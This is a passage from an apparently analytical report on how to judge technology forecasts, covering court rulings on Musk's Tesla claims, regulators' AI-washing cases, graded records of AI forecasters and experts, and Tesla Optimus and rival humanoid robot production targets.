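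Courts have applied these rules to Musk's forecasts twice. In 2017 Tesla said that production of its Model 3 car was "on track", and investors later sued over its goal of making 5,000 cars a week. They alleged that two employees had told Musk the deadline was impossible, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in January 2021. The court treated "on track" as a forecast and found that the investors had not shown that Musk shared his employees' view, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*. Anyone judging forecasts should therefore give "on track" very little weight, even though it sounds like a report on the present.

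The second case was about statements Musk and Tesla made about self-driving cars between 2019 and 2023. A lower court dismissed it in September 2024, ruling that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Electrek reported that Tesla's lawyers had called some of the timelines "mere puffing", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

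The investors' appeal failed in December 2025. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), which does not set a precedent, the Ninth Circuit found that at least four of the eight disputed timeline statements were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk did not honestly believe them. The judges also pointed to Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned.

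These rulings don't show that the forecasts were accurate. The judges were deciding whether the investors had a case for fraud, and someone can sincerely believe a date that the evidence doesn't support, as the students who misjudged their own theses did. Winning such a lawsuit should barely change how accurate we think the speaker is. Losing one would matter more, because it would suggest that the speaker knew better.

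### When regulators act

Regulators have had more success against "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what it can do. Most of these cases concern claims about what a product already does.

Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company told investors that the system completed at least 95% of orders without intervention. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff. On units that used Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order until June 2023. One executive had warned colleagues that January that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". In June, the company began testing a better version at a few restaurants, but it still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

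The case shows that formal filings and customer purchases, two of the stronger kinds of evidence, can both mislead. Presto claimed in five registration statements filed with the SEC that its product eliminated human order-taking. Restaurants had also installed the system, so anyone who relied on their purchases as evidence would have been wrong about the technology. Presto corrected the record in later filings, in late 2023, but only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. It would have been better to ask the company how many orders the system completed without help from staff on site or remote workers.

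In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law, and the company agreed without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's poor finances and cooperation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). By then Nasdaq had moved to remove Presto's shares from its exchange.

The outcome for Air AI was nominally harsher. The company sold small businesses a "conversational AI" that it claimed could replace customer service staff, along with coaching and licences to resell its services. The FTC (2025) alleged that some customers lost as much as $250,000, and that the company rarely paid the refunds it promised. A settlement announced on 24 March 2026 bans the owners from selling business opportunities. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the owners will pay only $50,000 because, according to the FTC, they can't afford the rest.

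Earlier penalties were also small. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not, as CFO Brew (2024) reported. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a company that can raise tens of millions of dollars on an exaggerated claim, as Presto did. Enforcement has continued, with an FTC action in May 2026 against the marketing business CMG, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But regulators act against few companies, usually years after the statements, so the lack of a case against a company is almost no evidence that its claims are true.

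## Whose forecasts have come true

Anyone judging a forecast should look at the forecaster's record after considering the base rate, the trend and the company's evidence. Most people who make predictions about AI have no record, because they gave no date or because nobody went back to check. A few groups and individuals made dated forecasts that were later checked, and the results show how far well-informed people missed and in which direction.

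### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If enthusiasm about AI inflates forecasts, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

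| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
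| OpenAI's risk grade for cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance of medium | Medium |
| OpenAI's risk grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance of high | High |
| OpenAI's risk grade for models acting on their own | Low | 65% chance of medium | Medium |
| OpenAI's risk grade for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance of high | Void |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's figure times twelve) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
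| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters were mostly right about test scores, which is fair but slightly generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. The SWE-bench miss is also larger than 7 points suggests, because the best score was already 71.7%. Respondents expected it to rise by about 16 points, and it rose by 9.

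The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups gave the forecast of 40%.

On Cybench, some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would hide good scores, since skill at hacking invites scrutiny. A similar suspicion may have lowered the forecast for weapons risk, but Epoch AI thinks most of that error came from underestimating how much AI could help amateurs. Under OpenAI's rule, a model qualified as "high" if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents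 correctly argued that the first was unlikely but gave too little weight to the second.

On the two questions about AI's wider effects, respondents greatly overestimated the growth in public concern and greatly underestimated revenue. They expected concern to grow about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. They expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would give $22 billion from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Their out-of-date baseline therefore explains about two-fifths of the shortfall in their forecast. The rest comes from underestimating growth, even though respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else.

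Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse here because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That is plausible, but two questions are too few to establish a pattern. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier contest, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmarks and, if anything, slightly overestimated economic indicators. A judge therefore can't correct new forecasts by adding a fixed amount to every revenue estimate.

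Respondents' views about the distant future did not predict their accuracy either. Those who expected very capable AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the others. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate overall, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Scoring the probabilities

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters commonly use the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

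Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for someone who is always certain and right to 1 for someone who is always certain and wrong. Answering 50% to every question gives 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful minimum standard.

Three of the survey's risk questions now have an answer, and all three answers are yes. The median respondent had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. The squared differences between these forecasts and the outcomes (counting yes as 1) are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question.

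This proves very little. If OpenAI had left its grade for weapons at medium, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.12, a good result. Even if the probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly right and the events were independent, a score of 0.26 or worse would occur about 40% of the time. The events weren't independent, because one company gave all three grades and a single improvement in its models could raise them together.

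A forecaster who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time must answer about 84 independent questions before her advantage over always saying 50% is twice as large as the random error in her average score. Hardly anyone has answered that many about AI. The number is high because her expected score of 0.21 is only 0.04 better than the score for always saying 50%, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

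The survey's 421 respondents answered up to eleven questions each, but there were only ten outcomes to check their forecasts against. Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this, because any surprise affects all of them at once. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of those for revenue. The revenue ranges were probably too narrow, but when 111 people misjudge the same boom, their errors are closer to one mistake than to 111 independent ones.

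### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* contains few probabilities, so the AI Futures Project graded it differently. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. It averaged the paces within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across categories. This produced the figure of about 65% in February 2026.

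The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to weight categories because it considered computing power less informative about AI's abilities, which is sensible, but the choice affects the dates people take from the exercise. In the scenario, AI starts to take over its own development at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months and happen at the end of 2027, while at 84% it would take 25 months and happen around May 2027.

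The score for how much AI speeds up AI research, 17%, pulled the average down for a debatable reason. When the group wrote the scenario, it overestimated how large this speed-up already was. It lowered its estimate after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start of the year. On the group's scale, this counted as very slow progress. A member explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a change of mind about the size of the speed-up, not how fast it was growing. The AI Futures Project told another reader that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. That objection has some merit, but the scenario's starting point was part of the forecast, and a reader who relied on it in April 2025 was misled.

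In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% in their calculations. This doesn't show a speed-up from February, because the two grades are based on different lists of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been well behind, and those for computing power in late 2025. Dropping these older items makes the grade more current. They also split the research speed-up into two items, one for publicly available AI and one for AI inside the companies.

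The largest miss in August was public attention to AI, which the group measured with a survey that showed no progress. Lifland and his co-authors wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more, because their impressions came from people who react to AI news. They agreed that an outsider should. Another objection was that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of pace. That seems right, and leaving attention out would have raised the grade.

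A single pace of progress also can't describe events that took a different course. The scenario has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and Lifland and his co-authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real lead in 2025 was two months at most. Other predictions were nearly certain to come true. The description of how companies train chatbots was already true when it was published, and the group admitted this was "an easy one".

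A grade for the scenario also doesn't measure the personal forecasts of everyone who wrote it. Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Progress at 75% of the scenario's speed would therefore reach that milestone earlier than he expected.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The survey's respondents chose to take part and mostly expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits panels with a wider range of views. These panels include superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

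In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and by 2025 it could grade 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
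| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event that happened, the Brier scores are 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. The four results share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they count as perhaps one or two independent surprises. The same people made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

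Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

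A newer panel repeated the error about AI's speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Both groups expected growth to slow sharply. If the 80% horizon kept pace with the 50% one, doubling every 131 days, it would reach nearly 6 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

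A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even if it badly misjudges the timing. In the same panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to the AI and careers writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). If the solution holds, the forecast has a respectable squared error of 0.16, although the event came about 14 years before the deadline. If the question had been about 2026, the experts would presumably have given a very low probability and scored terribly. It's better to ask forecasters about several dates, or for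 the year in which they think the event becomes more likely than not.

Researchers who had to name a year did much worse. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who sat on the institute's panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. His article has one of the few comparisons that include several kinds of forecaster. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

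He blames his errors partly on often forecasting a value halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. This was reasonable in early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress would last. He also misread small gains on tests that had barely been solved, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as two points out of a hundred rather than as a doubling that others might follow.

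AI systems may soon have longer records than any of these people. One won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can also have an AI forecast past events using only the information available beforehand. This produces many graded forecasts quickly, though the AI may have learned some of the answers in training.

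### Forecasters who grade themselves

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic on every test except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was little better than the median and off by almost half, even though the question covered only the following twelve months.

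Her review is credible because AI Digest had set the questions and decided the results. She also didn't blame her error on having misread the question as being about total revenue for 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She realised that she had reached her figure by multiplying the survey's baseline, so the misreading hadn't caused the error.

For 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours and combined revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies. Both predictions look too low. By early March she thought her time horizon prediction was too low, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and by July OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, according to Todd. She was too optimistic about most test scores one year and too pessimistic about AI's abilities the next, which is another reason not to expect a forecaster to keep erring in the same direction.

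The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest list of predictions. Each edition ends with about ten and grades the previous year's. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Forecasters who grade themselves have the most freedom with partial hits. The report's latest batch had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate is 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether a partial hit counts as zero, half or one. The forecasters tell readers to be suspicious of partial hits, and they publish a reason for every verdict. An outside reader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is quoted in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* praising them for grading themselves harshly. He thought they could have got away with claiming seven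 out of ten in a year when they claimed five.

It's hard to know whether 48% is good, because the writers deliberately choose unusual events, such as a particular takeover falling through, and nobody recorded beforehand how likely each one seemed. A score of 48% is excellent if well-informed readers would have given these events a 30% chance on average, but poor if they would have given them 60%. The breakdown by subject is even less certain. The report scored 38% on investment, but this comes from four predictions, and one more hit would have made it 63%. One of the misses was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

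Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, made dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. After eight years, he judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic". Many readers had considered him very pessimistic in 2018, so the enthusiasts he was arguing with were less accurate than he was.

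Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are safe in any field where products usually arrive late, and they stay correct if the product never arrives. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%. His predictions that something would happen by a given year are riskier, and several have proved wrong or look likely to. He expected space companies to fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but in January the more active of the two companies paused its flights for two years.

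Brooks also decides what his own predictions meant. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. To most passengers, Waymo's service looks like that. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks argues that it isn't what companies promised in 2018, because remote staff step in when the cars get confused. His argument has some merit, and he labels such verdicts "hemming and hawing". He also relaxed his definition for another prediction, about driverless taxis in 50 cities, which made it easier to prove him wrong. But a less sympathetic grader would have marked the 2032 prediction as a miss.

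Brooks's record is most useful for judging forecasts about machines that move through the physical world, such as his prediction that robots' hands will remain far clumsier than people's beyond 2036. It is much less useful for judging forecasts about software. He knows the limits of his expertise. In 2018 he almost predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing it. Forecasters who stay silent on subjects they don't understand will deservedly have better records.

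### A sceptic's list

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. He later graded the 17 he was most confident in, and counts 16 of them (94%) as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*.

Several of Marcus's predictions were worth making. Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus directly contradicted him and was right. Marcus also predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks he had agreed on with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. That prediction can be properly tested because it sets a threshold.

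Other predictions in Marcus's *25 AI Predictions for 2025* could hardly fail. He predicted that copyright lawsuits over AI would continue, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year, and that government AI safety institutes would have little legal power. Some predictions had no threshold. One embarrassing mistake in December would have been enough to confirm his prediction that errors of reasoning would "continue to haunt" AI.

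A high success rate on such a list doesn't prove skill, as Brier scores show. Marcus gave no percentages, but if high confidence means 90%, getting 16 of 17 right gives an excellent score of 0.057. A reader with no special knowledge who found the same statements obvious and gave each of them 95% would score slightly better, at 0.055. To measure skill, a judge has to compare a forecaster with somebody who used a simple rule on the same questions, and the rule "next year will be much like this year" does very well on this list.

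The published score also leaves out the riskier predictions. One medium-confidence prediction was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October, according to the AI Futures Project. The score excludes statements made elsewhere, too. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics, and Todd points out that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus does admit some errors, and wrote in his review of 2024 that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors.

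### Company leaders

Nobody seems to have scored company leaders' forecasts systematically. That would mean collecting every dated forecast a leader made over some period, setting a rule for judging each one and counting the results. The closest attempt is a small website, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had logged 11 forecasts and settled five, of which one had come true.

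Three of the five forecasts came from company leaders, and it marked all three as misses: Musk's guess about AI smarter than any human, Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce and Amodei's about code. The fourth miss was AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The one hit was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

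The AI Forecast Ledger states that it logs only the "loudest" predictions. These tend to be extreme, and extreme predictions fail more often than routine statements about next quarter's release. Such a list would show a low success rate even if company leaders were fairly accurate in general. The Ledger also gives each forecast a single verdict. Its scorecard omits the word "may" from Altman's forecast, and its verdict of "missed" for Amodei's doesn't separate the world's code from Anthropic's.

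Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His rule fits Amodei's forecast if the forecast was about Anthropic, since the company's own count was above 90% in September 2026, 18 months after Amodei spoke. The rule fails if the forecast was about programming in general, and it fails badly for Musk's promises about self-driving cars, some of which are more than five years overdue. It probably works best for what AI can do inside the company making the forecast, and worst for products that depend on factories, regulators or millions of customers.

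With so few settled cases, a leader's record should change an estimate only slightly. For example, we can count Altman's forecast about agents as an ordinary promise that he missed, and combine it with the 30% base rate for technology companies, giving the base rate the weight of four cases. His next promise then has an estimated 24% chance of coming true. If the forecast counts as correct under a fair reading of "may", the estimate is 44%.

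## The forecast of humanoid robots at work

Tesla missed both parts of Musk's January 2025 forecast. It built at most hundreds of Optimus robots that year, instead of several thousand, and they did very little useful work. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

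Nobody outside Tesla knows the exact number, and Musk did not give one when the question came up on that call. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) puts Tesla's share at nearly 5% of the world total, or just under 800 robots. Omdia, another market research firm, put the figure at about 150. Electrek, often a harsh critic of Musk, saw no evidence of even hundreds of robots.

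### Tesla's changing targets

Morris (2024) reported in *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* that Musk had pushed Optimus back, so the project had already been delayed once by January 2025. heise online's *Optimus Bot* (2025) cites The Information for the later cut to 2,000 robots. Longport, an investment platform, summarised the October 2025 plan. The newest dates in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026) and MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

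| Date | Target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Postponed in July 2024 |
| June 2024 | One or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" robots in low production for Tesla in 2025, and hopefully high production for other companies in 2026 | Low production, but no material use and no outside deliveries |
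| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built and doing useful things by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed |
| Later in 2025 | Internal target for the year reportedly cut to 2,000 | Missed |
| October 2025 | Production line to start before the end of 2026 | Met in October 2026 |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week in "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Open |
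| December 2026 | A useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Open |

Tesla kept its promise to start the production line. On 21 October 2026 it told shareholders that its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, were making their first production-quality robots. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) adds that the first ones go to an internal programme called Optimus Academy, where they collect training data before Tesla gives them factory jobs. Tesla did not publish how many it had made. A rate of 20,000 a week is just over a million a year, the line's full design capacity, so Musk was suggesting that the line could reach full capacity in little more than a year. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reported this as an aim to reach that rate by the end of 2027 and left out his "at least".

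At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk said that customers would "probably be able to get Optimus in about a year", according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. It is unclear which customers he meant. In November, Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026), a fan site's record of official statements, listed outside companies as the first buyers. After the meeting, however, Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026) reported that robots might start reaching homes within about a year.

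### How fast the date moved

One simple measure of drift is the number of months a target date has moved divided by the number of months between the two statements. In April 2024 Musk expected Optimus to be working in factories by the end of that year. In December 2026 he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the end of 2027. The date moved 36 months in about 31 months, a ratio of 1.2. Since the January 2025 forecast, it has moved 24 months in 22, a ratio of 1.1. Both ratios fall by up to 0.1 if "the fourth quarter" means the middle of the quarter.

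If the ratio *r* stays the same, a product promised in *w* months takes *w*/(1 − *r*) months to arrive. At a ratio of zero, it arrives on the promised date. At 0.5, a product promised in a year takes two years, because half of each month's progress is lost to delay. The wait grows without limit as *r* approaches one, and at one the product stays equally far away however much time passes. Musk predicted that useful Optimus robots were eight months away in April 2024, eleven months away in January 2025 and ten to thirteen months away in December 2026. His "about a year" is therefore of very little use for predicting when they will arrive.

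The ratio shouldn't be used to predict that Optimus will never arrive. It comes from only three statements, and the milestone changed between them to a harder one, since making a useful robot at scale is harder than putting some robots to work in Tesla's own factories. The date for starting production did not move between October 2025 and October 2026. A published count of robots built, or of hours worked without help, would be better evidence of progress than another date.

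### Hands, touch, reliability and training data

The robots' hands were the main reason the 2025 plan stopped, according to heise online. The muscles that close a person's fingers are mostly in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons. Tesla copied this arrangement, so a new hand can require a new forearm too, and its engineers were redesigning both. Milan Kovac, who had led the engineering, left in June 2025. Tesla's existing robots were doing fairly simple tasks, sorting batteries and carrying out inspections.

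A hand also needs a sense of touch. A person feels a glass start to slip and grips harder before seeing it move. The fingers often block a camera's view of the point of contact. Touch sensors have to fit on a fingertip, survive thousands of knocks and send readings that the robot's software can use.

Reliability is a separate problem, and Figure, a Californian robot maker, has published useful data on it. Its robots spent about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had run for more than 1,250 hours, roughly seven months of full-time work for one person, and had loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The company aimed to place more than 99% correctly. At exactly 99%, a robot would still misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift, and somebody would have to deal with each one. The forearm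 failed more often than any other component of the robots.

Training data for humanoid robots is scarce because until recently nobody had a reason to record physical work in the form robots need. Language models could learn from text people had already written, but robot makers have to collect their own examples. According to Steiner's transcript of the January 2025 call, Musk estimated that Optimus would eventually need at least ten times as much training as Tesla's cars.

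Tesla also had to develop the parts and their supply chain. On the call for the second quarter of 2026, Musk said Optimus would be harder to scale than any product Tesla had ever made, "because everything on the robot is new", according to AllMind's transcript. He had already described the lack of suitable parts in January 2025, right after predicting several thousand robots. He knew about most of the later difficulties when he made the forecast.

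### Can current methods learn dexterity?

Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he points out that neural networks learned to handle speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and prepare those signals. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch. Tesla and Figure were relying heavily on video of people doing tasks, which does not record the forces on their fingers. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in one experiment Brooks describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. If touch matters that much, robots will need data that more video cannot provide.

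Robot-learning researchers can reply that robots without touch sensors already do tasks that seem to require touch. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported in November 2025 that its robots, using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home and assembled real packaging boxes. Training the robots on human corrections and their own attempts, as well as on demonstrations, more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. In the same month, another company, Generalist AI, said that it had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation data and that performance improved predictably as it added more.

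Figure partly conceded the point in its reply by putting touch sensors in the fingertips of its next robot and cameras in the palms. In January 2026 it showed that robot taking a single pill out of an organiser and pushing a measured dose from a syringe. A robot running Figure's software also unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher over four minutes without human help. These are among the best results from a humanoid, but the company filmed them itself and did not say how many attempts failed.

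Brooks is probably right that video alone is not enough to teach robots dexterity. His argument is weaker against robots that also practise or have touch sensors, and companies are now trying both. None of these results shows a five-fingered humanoid handling small, unfamiliar objects as well as a person, all day, so his forecast about dexterity hasn't been contradicted yet. But many jobs don't require that, so a judge should ask separately whether robots can match human hands and whether they can pay for themselves in a warehouse.

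The founder of the Chinese maker UBTECH has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Half speed might be good enough if nobody has to stand beside the robot, because a robot that works 20 hours a day at that speed does as much as a person does in ten hours. Reliability may therefore matter more than dexterity for the first useful jobs.

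Humanoid robots have improved much faster at walking and running than at using their hands. At Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people can, and 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). A race is a good test of balance and batteries, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a robot could fasten a cable.

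### What other makers promised and delivered

Three Chinese companies have sold far more humanoids than Tesla. The table's totals are approximate because they combine Counterpoint's counts for the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026) with its third-quarter shares, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

| Maker | Promise | Shipped | Main buyers and uses |
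|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026 | About 14,300 by the end of September | Theme parks, rental for shows, data collection, some factories |
| Unitree | Up to 20,000 in 2026 | About 11,200 by the end of September | Laboratories, universities, developers, entertainment |
| UBTECH | 5,000 of its factory model in 2026, raised from 2,000–3,000 | About 4,100 of all models by the end of September | Car and electronics makers, reception desks, exhibitions |
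| Figure | A possible 100,000 over four years, from early 2025 | A few hundred at most in 2025, tens in the first half of 2026 | BMW |
| Agility | Hundreds in its factory's first year, later more than 10,000 a year | No more than tens in the first half of 2026 | Warehouses, for moving plastic crates |
| 1X | Trials in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of 2025 | No more than tens in the first half of 2026 | Households |

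AgiBot made its promise in July 2026, in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). To reach even 40,000, the company would have to ship about 25,700 robots in the last three months of the year, more than five times what it shipped in the previous three. The forecast will almost certainly fail, even though it came from the market leader and covered only the next six months. Still, AgiBot is growing very fast. It shipped about 5,000 robots in all of 2025 and nearly three times that in the first nine months of 2026.

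The American figures for 2026 come from IDC's ranking of the ten largest makers, reported in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026). Figure came tenth, having shipped tens of robots. Tesla, Agility and 1X were not on the list, so they presumably shipped no more than Figure did. Agility has nevertheless done some of the best-documented paid work. It reported in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 crates at a warehouse in the US state of Georgia.

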